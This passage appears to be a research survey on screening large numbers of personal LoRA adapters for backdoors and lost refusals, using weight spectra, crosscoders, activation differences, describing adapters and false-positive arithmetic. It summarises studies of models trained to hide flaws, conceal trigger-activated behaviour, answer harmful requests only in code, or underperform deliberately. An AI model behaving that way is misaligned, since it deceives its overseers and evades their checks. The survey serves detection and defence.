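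2. Compute u₁ for each matrix that connects the text prompt to the image. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 there are 16 of these.
3. Give the vectors a consistent sign and join them into one row of 12,480 numbers.
4. Train a simple classifier on the rows to predict the subject.

The choice of u₁ follows from a simple model of a subject adapter, ΔW = γwaᵀ, where a is the cue that activates the change, w is the direction that produces the subject, and γ is the strength. For this matrix, u₁ equals w up to sign, whatever the values of γ and a, so an uploader can rescale the adapter or choose another trigger word without changing u₁.

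The team compared u₁ with other summaries on 957 adapters in seven subject categories, including birds, textures and faces.

| Summary of ΔW | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Three strongest output directions | 0.985 |
| Strongest output direction, u₁ | 0.979 |
| Eight largest singular values per matrix | 0.959 |
| Frobenius norm per matrix | 0.850 |
| Strongest input direction, v₁ | 0.822 |

Output directions did best, but singular values were close behind, which is surprising because singular values identified picture subjects so poorly in Putterman and colleagues' experiment. This may partly be because each category came from its own dataset, so a classifier could do well by recognising the dataset. Africa and colleagues tested this possibility for u₁ with birds from two sources. A classifier trained on birds from one source recognised those from the other with an AUROC of 0.77 or 0.85, against 0.957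 when the training data included both sources. So u₁ contains information about the subject, but some of the high score comes from the source.

The age test avoids this problem because all 300 adapters were trained on faces from one dataset. The classifier separated adult, youth and child faces with an AUROC of 0.993. Predictions of an adapter's rank, learning rate or optimiser from u₁ were roughly at chance, which should reassure operators worried about detectors that learn the training settings.

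When the team applied the age classifier to 627 adapters on unrelated subjects, it made no prediction with more than 70 percent confidence. They also tried flagging adapters that looked unusual, without using labelled examples of age. This method detected unfamiliar textures and scenes but scored 0.49 on unfamiliar age adapters. Age was the property that mattered most for safety and it didn't stand out, so operators may not be able to rely on unsafe adapters looking different from the rest of the fleet.

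### Hidden subjects and unstable directions

To test concealment, the team trained 60 adapters that showed a particular age group only when the prompt contained a rare trigger word. The classifier's AUROC was 0.83 on these adapters, compared with 1.00 on matching adapters without a trigger. The team describes 0.83 as far above chance, but they use a chance level of 0.33, which applies to accuracy with three groups. Chance AUROC is 0.5, so the margin is smaller than they suggest. The child group remained the easiest to recognise, with an AUROC of 0.96.

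An adapter that learns several things poses a more basic difficulty. Its strongest direction may belong to the harmless part, as in the earlier example of a task with strength 3 and a trigger with strength 1. The strongest direction can also be unstable. Africa and colleagues prove that if the gap between the two largest singular values is g, and something adds a disturbance of size ε smaller than g, the sine of the angle by which u₁ moves is at most

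ε / (g − ε)

With singular values 3 and 1, the gap is 2, and a disturbance of 0.5 can turn u₁ by up to about 19 degrees. If both values are 2, the gap is zero and no single direction is strongest. Personal adapters learn a person's style, topics and habits together, so some of their matrices may have no clearly strongest direction. The team's image adapters each learned one concept, and the team warns that real adapters vary more.

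Random noise and lower numerical precision had little effect on the detector. Africa and colleagues found two other ways to evade it that worked moderately well, but withheld the details.

They also compared u₁ with a method that runs each adapter on random noise and records its activations. Across the seven categories, the activation method scored slightly higher, 0.986 against 0.976. Combining the two raised the score to between 0.993 and 0.995, so each detected something the other missed.

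### Training a model to describe a weight change

Researchers have also trained models to describe a weight change in words, rather than interpreting its directions one by one. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) do this with a second adapter in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They made 4,760 small adapters, each of which taught a model to keep mentioning one topic, such as basketball, but only after a secret three-digit code. They then used 4,660 of these to train the describing adapter. When someone adds it to a fine-tuned model and asks "What topic were you trained on?", the model should name the topic.

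On the 100 remaining adapters, a judging model gave Qwen3 4B's answers an average of 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. Without the describing adapter, the fine-tuned model's answers to the same question scored 1.21. The method also worked on kinds of triggers that were not in its training data. It requires running the model, so it isn't a weight-only screen, but asking one question per adapter takes far less compute than searching for an unknown trigger.

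Describing adapters have failed in ways that limit their use. One trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 when asked to summarise news that a model had learned, and one trained on news scored 1.22 on hidden topics. Goel and colleagues also trained a version to report the secret trigger code, but it got none of 100 right on any of five models. They suspect that recovering a trigger is inherently harder, like working out a password from a program that can only check it.

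Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, got much broader results by training on several hundred versions of Llama 3.3 70B with many kinds of behaviour. They also added preference training that rewards accurate descriptions over invented ones. Their main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden flaws that they were trained not to disclose. An automated investigator identified the flaw 59 percent of the time when it could use the describing adapter, against 53 percent with the next-best tool.

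A second test is more relevant to lost refusals. The team made nine models that answer harmful requests when both the request and the answer are in code, but behave normally in plain text, so an ordinary refusal test would find nothing wrong. The describing adapter's answers led to a correct report at least once for seven of the nine models, and 58 percent of the time overall. The adapter reported that the model had stopped refusing, but never mentioned the code.

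These scores are generous because the investigator could make ten guesses per model and the system in the second test could make five, and one correct guess was enough for credit. An operator whose adapters are mostly harmless would care more about false positives. In a test on two models that deliberately underperform, 33.0 percent of the adapter's answers described this behaviour, but so did 15.8 percent of its answers about models without it. Those comparison models all had some other hidden flaw, so the rate for harmless models could be different.

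Accuracy on held-out behaviours of familiar kinds also rose with model size, from 38 percent with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 77 percent with a 14-billion one. Personal adapters on phones would use models closer to the smaller size. Shenoy and colleagues also found that a model with 52 related flaws reported 16 of them but never named the goal behind them.

### Describing any change

In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) criticise earlier methods for readily inventing descriptions of weight changes that contain no information. They train a separate copy of the base model, the Reader, to describe changes that they temporarily add to its weights. The question they ask the Reader gives no hint about what a change contains. A quarter of the training cases are controls with either no change or random noise, for which the correct answer is that the model has learned nothing.

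The Reader learned from about 17,000 weight changes, half teaching a fact and half a behaviour. On weight changes it had not seen, its Pass@100 was 2 percent for facts and 16 percent for behaviours. Pass@100 normally means that at least one of 100 attempts was right, so these figures overstate how often a single attempt succeeds. The task is harder than Goel and colleagues', where each describing adapter had to give only one kind of answer, either a topic or a news headline. The Reader did pick up some signal, as the right description was about 13 percent more likely per token when the Reader was given the matching weight change than when it was given another of the same type.

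That suggests using the Reader to score descriptions that the operator supplies, such as "this model has learned to refuse less". The Reader could also be used to calculate which weight changes make that description more likely, and the result could serve as a weight template, much like the gradient from Nadaf's experiments. Chen and colleagues haven't tried this as a screen, but they have used the same calculation to choose weights to delete from the original model. Deleting 0.5 percent of the eligible rows raised its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 57.9 to 64.1 percent when they aimed for more refusals, and lowered it to 55.4 percent when they aimed for fewer. Both changes went in the intended direction, but the 2.5-point drop is a small effect on which to base an alarm.

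## Comparing the two models' activations on ordinary text

An operator can learn more about an adapter by running it and the base model on the same ordinary text and comparing their activations. At a given layer and token, the difference between the two models is

δ = h_adapted − h_base

where h is the list of activations. Unlike singular values, δ shows the sign of a change. Swapping an adapter for its negative would exactly reverse its direct contribution to that layer's output and, for a small change, roughly reverse δ in later layers too.

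The difference in activations has several thousand entries per token, and a single entry rarely means anything on its own. Researchers interpret the difference either by learning a dictionary of features for both models together or by averaging it over many texts.

### How a crosscoder works

A language model represents more concepts than it has activations in a layer, so it spreads each concept over many activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to separate the concepts again. It rewrites the activations as a sum of directions from a long list, using only a few for any one token. Researchers call these directions features (or latents), and many match a recognisable concept. For example, one feature in an Anthropic model is active on words that express uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional".

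Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended the idea to two models at once. Their crosscoder, which they developed at Anthropic, works as follows:

1. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same text, and record the activations of both at one layer, usually the middle one.
2. Pass both sets of activations through one encoder, which gives each feature j a single strength f_j for that token. Most strengths are zero.
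3. Reconstruct each model's activations as a sum of features. The strengths are the same for both models, but each feature has one direction for the base model, d_j^base, and another for the tuned model, d_j^tuned.
4. Adjust the encoder and the directions over millions of tokens to make the loss as small as possible.
5. Compare the lengths of each feature's two directions.

For one token, the loss is

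‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_tuned − ĥ_tuned‖² + λ · sum of f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^tuned‖)

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The first two terms penalise reconstruction errors. The third penalises the use of features, which keeps the list of active ones short, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

If a concept exists only in the tuned model, a base direction for it would add to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training should shrink that direction to zero. The sorting score in step 5 uses this:

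Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d^tuned‖ − ‖d^base‖) / the larger of the two lengths)

If both directions have length 2, the score is 0.5. If the tuned direction has length 2 and the base direction has length 0, the score is 1, and in the reverse case it is 0. Researchers typically count features scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, those above 0.9 as tuned-only and those below 0.1 as base-only.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The features fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Some base-only features represented conversations at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But the researchers picked these examples by hand, and they could not readily interpret most of the model-specific features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken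 and colleagues later found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such features are hard to interpret because they tend to be active often and on unrelated things.

The shared group also contained a few thousand features whose directions in the two models barely matched or pointed in opposite ways. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the tuned model uses an old concept in a new way in these cases. An adapter that weakens refusals could produce a feature like this, since *DataShield* found that models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after fine-tuning but comply more readily. An operator who checked only the features unique to the tuned model would miss such a feature.

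### Features that only look new

Some features labeled tuned-only are also present in the base model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) traced these errors to the penalty term, which can produce them in two ways.

Complete shrinkage occurs when the crosscoder's penalty on vector length removes a concept's weak direction in the base model. Suppose a single concept contributes a vector of length c to a model's activations, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with length s. The loss is (c − s)² + λs, which is smallest when s = c − λ/2, or s = 0 if that is negative. With λ = 1, a contribution of 3 in the tuned model becomes 2.5, while a contribution of 0.4 in the base model becomes 0. The concept then looks new, although fine-tuning only strengthened it.

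Latent decoupling splits one shared concept into two features. A shared feature with strength f and two directions of length 1 adds 2f to the penalty. A base-only copy and a tuned-only copy, each with strength f and one direction of length 1, together also add 2f. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared version, and Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and tuned-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

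They check a suspicious feature by measuring how much of it the base model's activations contain. Their method, latent scaling, finds the multiple β of the feature that best fits those activations:

β_base = sum of f (d^tuned · h_base) / (‖d^tuned‖² · sum of f²)

where both sums run over many tokens. The same calculation on the tuned model gives β_tuned. If β_base / β_tuned is close to 0, the feature really is specific to the tuned model, and if it is close to 1, both models have it equally. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its errors shows which of the two problems caused the mistake.

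On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of these failed the check. The remedy was to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text, here an average of 100 features per token. Splitting a concept into two features then uses up two of these limited places instead of one. Most of the chat-only features from this version passed the check.

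The researchers also tested whether the features affected behaviour. They added the features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the output probabilities were from those of the real chat model. At the start of a response, the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK features closed 50 percent of the gap and the other half closed 6 percent. Ranking the standard crosscoder's features by the lengths of their directions gave no such separation.

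All the features together closed 78 percent of the gap at the start of a response and 59 percent over whole responses. But over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the features did. The activations can therefore contain a behaviour that the dictionary misses.

Several BatchTopK features concerned refusals and were quite specific. One was active on a hostile remark about French people but not on a question about building a bomb. About 40 percent of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate a user's message from the reply. A comparison using only web pages, which contain no such markers, could miss much of what chat training changes, so an operator should include ordinary conversations.

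### Finding small changes

Chat training changes a model much more than a personal adapter would. A crosscoder learns to reconstruct everything in both models, so a small change that affects few tokens hardly alters the loss, and the limited places go to features that both models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, made three changes to correct this:

- They set aside 80 percent of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models.
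- They added a loss term for δ itself, which only those features can reduce.
- They had the base model answer 100,000 ordinary prompts and the tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran both models on all the answers. The tuned model's habits show up in its own answers, so nobody has to guess which prompts would reveal them.

The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known flaw or quirk. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, and others showed emergent misalignment after training on bad advice. One gave hints about a secret word, and another had picked up a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. The researchers counted a behaviour as recovered if steering with a feature (adding or subtracting its direction while the model ran) changed the behaviour as expected, and the text that most activated the feature also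 matched the behaviour.

| Method | Behaviours recovered, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Designated shared features (an earlier design from Anthropic) | 6 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active features | 4 or 5 (the paper gives both) |
| BatchTopK, 400 active features | 4 |

In the organisms with emergent misalignment, the method also found a feature that controlled refusals. Adding its direction made both the base and the tuned model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them answer harmful ones. The organisms' developers had trained them on bad advice, not on refusals, so a crosscoder can detect a safety side effect that nobody was looking for.

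Kassem and colleagues also report that their method has no false positives at the level of whole models, but they count organisms in which a method found nothing useful, and those are misses. Their closest test of false alarms compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The score they use to sort features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means that both models share the feature, so the method doesn't find false differences between identical models. A harmless personal adapter does differ from its base model, however, so a crosscoder should find features specific to it, and someone would still have to decide whether any of them matter.

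Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and GPT-OSS 20B with a DeepSeek model, training each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations. They reserved a separate section of the dictionary for each model. The features they found included one in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, one in Llama for American exceptionalism, and one in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering with these features changed the models' answers accordingly.

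A service that replaces its base model could use this extension to compare the old model with the new one, but it is unnecessary for adapters that share a base model. In a synthetic test with known concepts, the reserved sections helped the crosscoder find more of the concepts specific to one model, usually with more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than flagging too many. That is reasonable for a single comparison before a release, but with a million adapters, even one false feature per adapter would give reviewers a million features to read.

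A crosscoder may not be worth the effort even for one pair of models. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that asking a language model to describe how two models' behaviour differs worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually gave more abstract descriptions. But this approach relies on the models' behaviour, so an operator using it would be back to behavioural testing.

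### Averaging the first few tokens

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that reading a fine-tuned model may not require a dictionary at all. Their Activation Difference Lens (ADL) has four steps:

1. Run both models on 10,000 web texts and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each.
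2. Compute δ for every text and average it separately for each of the five positions.
3. Turn each average into words. One way is to compare it with the model's vocabulary vectors, as with singular vectors. Another, called Patchscope, inserts the average into a prompt that repeats words in a fixed pattern and records which word the model predicts next.
4. Add a scaled copy of the average to the activations while the tuned model answers 20 harmless requests, as strongly as possible without making the text incoherent.

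Differences that depend on a particular text tend to cancel out in the average, which leaves whatever fine-tuning added regardless of the text. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced text about baking a cake. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". The web texts were not chosen for their subject.

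The researchers tested ADL on 33 model organisms with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They gave the results to an automated investigator, GPT-5, and asked it to describe what each model had learned. A second version of the investigator could only chat with the base and tuned models. A grader scored the answers from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant the investigator had identified the general topic.

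| Investigator | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results and 5 prompts to the models | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results only | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The middle row matters most for a service with many adapters, because that investigator sent no prompts of its own. It used lists of words and the answers to the same 20 harmless requests, which the service could collect automatically for each adapter.

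Kassem and colleagues found that Delta-Crosscoder scored about as well as ADL on emergent misalignment and false facts. Both got full marks on the secret-word game, and ADL did better on the model that had learned a preference for cats. Delta-Crosscoder trained on about 200 million tokens for each pair of models, whereas ADL computes its averages from 50,000 tokens. The comparison was not exact, because they used their own grader and ADL's best published scores.

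*Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a different way to describe δ in words. Researchers trained a language model to answer questions about activations, then gave it the difference between a base model's activations and a tuned model's. It recognised a model trained on risky financial advice even when the prompt had nothing to do with money. The method resembles the describing adapters of Goel and colleagues, except that its input is a change in activations instead of weights.

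All these methods raise a privacy problem for personal adapters. Steering with the averaged difference produced text that closely resembled the fine-tuning data, which for a personal adapter would be the user's emails and messages. An operator might have an automated system read the text and report only a safety verdict, but the text would still exist during the check.

### Mixed training data weaken the trace

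The ADL paper suggests that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always leaning towards baking. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the tuned model's activations along the averaged difference with the base model's. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text.

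More varied training data seems to leave a weaker trace. The researchers trained models on 40,000 documents containing false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary web documents. Even one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts made the trace much weaker. When half the documents were ordinary, the investigators never averaged above a grade of 2. Llama 3.2 1B lost its trace at the lowest level of mixing, but it also absorbed the false facts less well. Chat training on data covering many subjects left little or no trace.

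A person's data are mixed in this way. Someone's history may contain work emails, shopping lists and messages to relatives, which share the writer's style, language and name. The averaged difference would therefore mostly show harmless habits. Anything unsafe would probably come from a small share of the examples. Only about 1 in 23 training examples for Lelle's adapter were poisoned, while 1 document in 3 still contained false facts in the most diluted mixture of the ADL experiments.

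Safety erosion might survive the averaging better than a backdoor, because it can come from the training data as a whole. If an adapter makes the model a little more compliant with every request, the change should appear in ordinary conversations too. An operator could look for it in four steps:

1. Run the base model once on harmful and harmless requests, and compute the direction in its activations that separates refusing from complying.
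2. Run each adapted model on a fixed set of ordinary requests.
3. Average δ at the marker where the reply begins, since so many chat-only features are active on such markers.
4. Measure how far the average points along the refusal direction, and whether it points towards refusing or away from it.

Comparing the two models' activations on ordinary text would use harmful requests only once for the whole fleet of adapters, and it would preserve the sign of the change, which spectral statistics lose. No published study appears to have tested this method on adapters trained on ordinary users' data. It could fail if safety erosion changes the model's behavior only on harmful requests.

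*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) works better on mixed data than averaging activations does. It compares the two models' logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For each position in a set of web texts, it lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. Averaging activations needs a strong, constant signal, but the counts can pick up a word that fine-tuning has made consistently more likely, even if the model would still almost never write it.

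The method found more relevant words than ADL at every mixing ratio up to two ordinary documents for each one about the false facts. An investigator given these words also got better grades. On models that other researchers had trained to have many hidden biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases.

Kocher and colleagues can also sort the words into groups that tend to rise together. For a model trained on both baking and computer code, one group was about baking and another was mostly about code. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the invented training documents. For a personal adapter, such groups might help separate a user's sign-off from signs of an unsafe change.

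However, the published version counts only tokens whose scores rise. A model that refuses less often may give lower scores to words such as "sorry" and "cannot", so an operator would also have to count the tokens whose scores fall the most. The operator would also have to use conversations, since web pages rarely contain requests that a model might refuse.

The training method also affects how easily researchers can read a flaw. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 organisms from two models of about a billion parameters each, using seven training methods to teach three quirks: false baking facts, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when the subject was military. They adjusted the training so that every version of a quirk showed it about equally often. The versions in *AuditBench* (2026), the collection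 on which Shenoy and colleagues tested their describing adapter, are not matched in this way.

The researchers then tried to read the quirks with activation oracles, steering and two methods that turn activations into words. In most cases, some versions of the same quirk were much easier to read than others. No training method consistently produced the models that were easiest to read. But models were often harder to read when the researchers had worked the quirk into the original preference training, where it was one pattern among many. Models that had learned a quirk from another model's answers were harder still.

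Operators train personal adapters after the base model is finished, as with the easy organisms, but the adapters learn any unsafe habit alongside everything else in the data, as the hard organisms do. ADL's 91 percent success rate is therefore probably too optimistic for personal adapters. It was also measured only on models that had something to find, and none of these experiments gives a false positive rate for harmless adapters.

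### One dictionary for many adapters

An operator can store the base model's activations and reuse them, so reading an averaged difference requires only running each adapted model. A crosscoder takes more work because it has to learn a dictionary for each pair of models. A million adapters would need a million training runs, each on roughly the 100 to 200 million tokens or activation pairs used in 2026, and each run would produce a new set of features to interpret. Crosscoders will be practical for a fleet only if many adapters can share one dictionary.

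Lindsey and colleagues pointed out that a crosscoder can in principle cover more than two models, and they trained one on three models of different sizes. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses a joint dictionary of features to follow one model through its training, which avoids learning a separate dictionary for each saved version. Like personal adapters, these saved versions are many near-copies of the same network. But a joint dictionary has to be trained on all the models together, and a personal service gains new users, and so new adapters, every day.

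In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) found a way to add models to a dictionary that has already been trained. They trained one dictionary on four models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters, and then froze it. To add a fifth, they trained only an encoder that translates the new model's activations into the existing features and a decoder that translates them back, so the descriptions of the features stay the same. One of the original four was a base Llama model. When they added its chat version, the shared dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations as well as a dictionary trained for that model alone.

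This removes the work of interpreting features for each model, but it still requires some training, and the result is large. With 20,000 features and a model 4,096 numbers wide, an encoder and decoder together hold about 164 million numbers, nearly 40 times as many as one of the personal adapters that Sui and colleagues studied.

The method is also designed for a different purpose, since it rewards the models for using the same features. Most features in the finished dictionary served all four models about equally. Something that only one adapter had learned might have no feature of its own, and would then end up in the reconstruction error. An unusually large error could warn an operator, but it would not show what had changed. Ognev and colleagues tested only one chat model and no LoRA adapters.

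A simpler option is to train one sparse autoencoder on the base model and use it for every adapter. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that such dictionaries mostly still work after fine-tuning. They suspect a crosscoder is the better choice when fine-tuning takes a large fraction of the compute used for the original training, but a personal adapter takes a tiny fraction. The operator would interpret the features once, choose those related to harmful requests and refusals, and measure their activations in every adapted model on the same conversations. Latent scaling might help here too, since Minder and colleagues suggest trying it on other kinds of dictionary.

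No published study appears to have tried any of these designs on a large collection of LoRA adapters. A dictionary from the base model is better for detecting safety erosion than backdoors, because the base model already has features for refusing, which an adapter can only strengthen or weaken. A backdoor may depend on a combination of words that had no special meaning in the base model, in which case the dictionary would have no feature for it.

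## Cost and false alarms when screening a million adapters

Nobody appears to have published a trial of these methods on a large fleet of personal adapters, but arithmetic gives a rough idea of what would happen. Suppose 100 adapters in a fleet of a million are unsafe, and a weight-only screen catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the 999,900 harmless ones. The operator then has

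90 + 9,999 = 10,089

flagged adapters, of which 90 are unsafe. The precision, or share of flagged adapters that are unsafe, is 0.9 percent.

Since only 0.01 percent of the fleet is unsafe, a flagged adapter is about 89 times as likely to be unsafe as a random one. This ratio is called the enrichment. Whether that enrichment makes the screen worth running depends on what the operator does with flagged adapters.

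### A first stage or a verdict

Suppose a behavioural test takes one GPU-minute per adapter. Testing all million adapters would take 694 GPU-days. Testing only the flagged ones would take 7, but would miss the ten unsafe adapters that the screen did not flag. If the behavioural test has the same error rates as the screen, it would flag 81 unsafe adapters and about 100 harmless ones. A small team could investigate all 181, and nearly half would be unsafe.

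This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If their mistakes overlap, more than 100 harmless adapters would reach the investigators. For example, a user's habitual sign-off might cause false alarms in both a spectral screen and a method such as BAIT, which searches for memorised sentences.

The same screen would be a bad way to decide which adapters are unsafe. If the operator deleted every flagged adapter without checking further, 111 users with harmless adapters would lose their personalised model for each unsafe adapter removed. One person would need 42 working weeks to investigate all 10,089 flagged adapters at ten minutes each, and 99 out of every 100 investigations would find nothing unsafe. For half of the flagged adapters to be unsafe, the screen would have to catch the same 90 unsafe adapters while wrongly flagging only about one harmless adapter in 11,000.

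These results depend heavily on prevalence. The table keeps the same error rates and changes only the number of unsafe adapters in the fleet.

| Unsafe adapters | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 89 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 83 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 48 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 9 |

Planted backdoors probably belong near the top of the table, and safety erosion could belong near the bottom. The bottom row is encouraging only if a weight-only screen can detect erosion with these error rates, which nobody has shown. An operator with that much erosion could also discover it without a screen. A behavioural test of 300 randomly chosen adapters would include about 30 that had lost some of their safeguards, which is enough evidence to change the training recipe for everyone.

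### How little a weak screen adds

A 90 percent catch rate with 1 percent false positives is also better than most of the published results on unfamiliar attacks. AUROC alone doesn't determine how many unsafe adapters a screen catches at a given false positive rate, so some assumption about the scores is necessary. A common one is that the scores of harmless and unsafe adapters follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is then

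d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. An AUROC of 0.65 gives a distance of only 0.54, so the two curves overlap almost completely.

| AUROC | Example | Unsafe adapters caught, out of 100, at 1% false positives | Harmless adapters flagged in order to catch 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | The screen in the calculation above | 90 | 9,999 |
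| 0.943 | Z-PEFT's average on news attacks left out of training | 46 | about 170,000 |
| 0.65 | Lelle's statistic on Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | about 769,000 |

With the weakest screen, the operator would investigate about 10,000 adapters and find four unsafe ones, compared with one if it picked 10,000 at random. To catch 90 unsafe adapters with this screen, the operator would have to investigate more than three-quarters of the fleet, so it might as well test every adapter.

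The bell-curve assumption fits the little evidence there is. On the 7B model, Lelle found that 8 of 19 poisoned adapters, or 42 percent, scored higher than all four clean ones. A cut-off at the highest of four clean scores has an expected false positive rate of 20 percent. Under the bell-curve assumption, the screen would catch 38 percent of poisoned adapters at that rate.

### What zero false positives in 50 can show

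The false positive rate matters more than any other number in these calculations, and current tests measure it badly. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false positives among 50 harmless test adapters for each base model. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 50 is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This falls to 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

so the result is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with any true rate up to 5.8 percent. In a fleet of a million that could mean 58,000 false flags.

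Pooling the results from the three base models gives no false positives in 150 harmless adapters, which lowers the upper bound on the false positive rate to 2 percent. But each base model had its own detector with its own cut-off, and an operator would use only one. Showing that a single detector's false positive rate is below 1 percent takes 299 harmless adapters without a false alarm. It takes 2,995 for 0.1 percent and 29,956 for 0.01 percent.

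Even these numbers hold only if the test adapters resemble the ones being screened. The 50 harmless test adapters came from only four datasets. If false alarms depend mainly on the kind of training data, the same formula with 4 in place of 50 gives an upper bound of 53 percent on the false-alarm rate. This count is pessimistic, but a million users would supply close to a million different datasets.

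### What the computing would cost

Lelle calculated his statistic in under one second per adapter on a single CPU thread, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At that rate, a million adapters would take less than 12 days on one thread, or about five hours on a machine running 56 threads at full speed. The matrices in the 7B version are 2.3 times as wide, so the total might rise to 27 CPU-days if the time grows in proportion. Reading the files would add a little more time. A million adapters take up 8.4 terabytes at 8.4 megabytes each, the size that Sui and colleagues projected.

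The other detectors take longer. The table scales up the running times that Pitzalis and colleagues measured on a machine with 56 logical cores.

| Detector | Time per adapter | A million adapters on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral detector (earlier version) | 0.09 seconds | 1 day |
| Z-PEFT | 1.9 seconds | 22 days |
| PEFTGuard | 10 seconds | 118 days |

The first two detectors should run faster on personal adapters, which usually have lower ranks, but PEFTGuard would speed up less. Z-PEFT's statistics for a million adapters would take up about 200 gigabytes.

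Activation comparisons have no comparable published timings, so these estimates assume, for illustration, that one GPU processes 10,000 tokens per second. Running an adapter on 1,000 tokens of conversation would then take a tenth of a second, or 1.2 GPU-days for a million adapters. Loading and switching adapters could easily take longer than the computation, and one extra second per adapter would add 12 GPU-days. The 50,000 tokens that the Activation Difference Lens uses would take 58 GPU-days, not counting any steering or automated investigation.

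GPU time costs much more than time on a single CPU thread, but a service that can afford to train a million adapters can probably afford either kind of check. The low cost of weight-only screening therefore matters less as a reason to use it. Behavioural testing is harder to budget for because its cost grows with the number of prompts and the length of the answers.

Training a crosscoder for every adapter would take too much compute. At the same speed, running 100 million tokens through one adapted model takes 2.8 hours, so a million adapters would take about 317 GPU-years, not counting the training of the dictionaries. The 10,089 flagged adapters would take more than three GPU-years. The 181 left after a second check would take three GPU-weeks, so a crosscoder might be useful at that stage for finding out what the remaining adapters have learned.

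An operator would also have to repeat the screen whenever it retrained the adapters. With monthly retraining and a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each time, about 11 percent of harmless users would trigger at least one alarm in a year.

### What adapter hubs check today

Public hubs already scan files at this scale, but for malicious code rather than unsafe weight changes. Some file formats can run code when opened. The best known is pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. An attacker can hide a program in a pickled model and take over the computer of anyone who loads it.

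Hugging Face scans every uploaded file for malware each time the uploader changes a repository, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. It also shows results from outside security companies, including Protect AI. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Its scanner looks for hidden code, archives that write files where they shouldn't, and backdoors built into a model's structure. VirusTotal (2025), which also works with Hugging Face, describes adding tools that look for similar file-format problems.

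These checks don't examine what a model learned in training. An adapter file that contains only numbers and no code would normally pass all of them even if the adapter had a backdoor. An operator that trains its own adapters and saves them in such a format has little need for these checks.

The hubs' experience with false alarms is more relevant. JFrog (2025), a security company that had just joined the Hugging Face programme, analysed the models that pickle scanning had marked unsafe and concluded that more than 96 percent were false positives. One was a test file labelled as harmless in its name. The scanners had flagged a common Python function that fetches part of an object by name, which both attackers and ordinary machine-learning software use. JFrog also counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including one with 3 million downloads a month, and says that users ignore the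 label as a result.

JFrog sells a competing scanner, so its figures need independent confirmation. If they are right, up to 4 percent of pickle alarms were correct, which is still about four times the precision of the screen in the first calculation.

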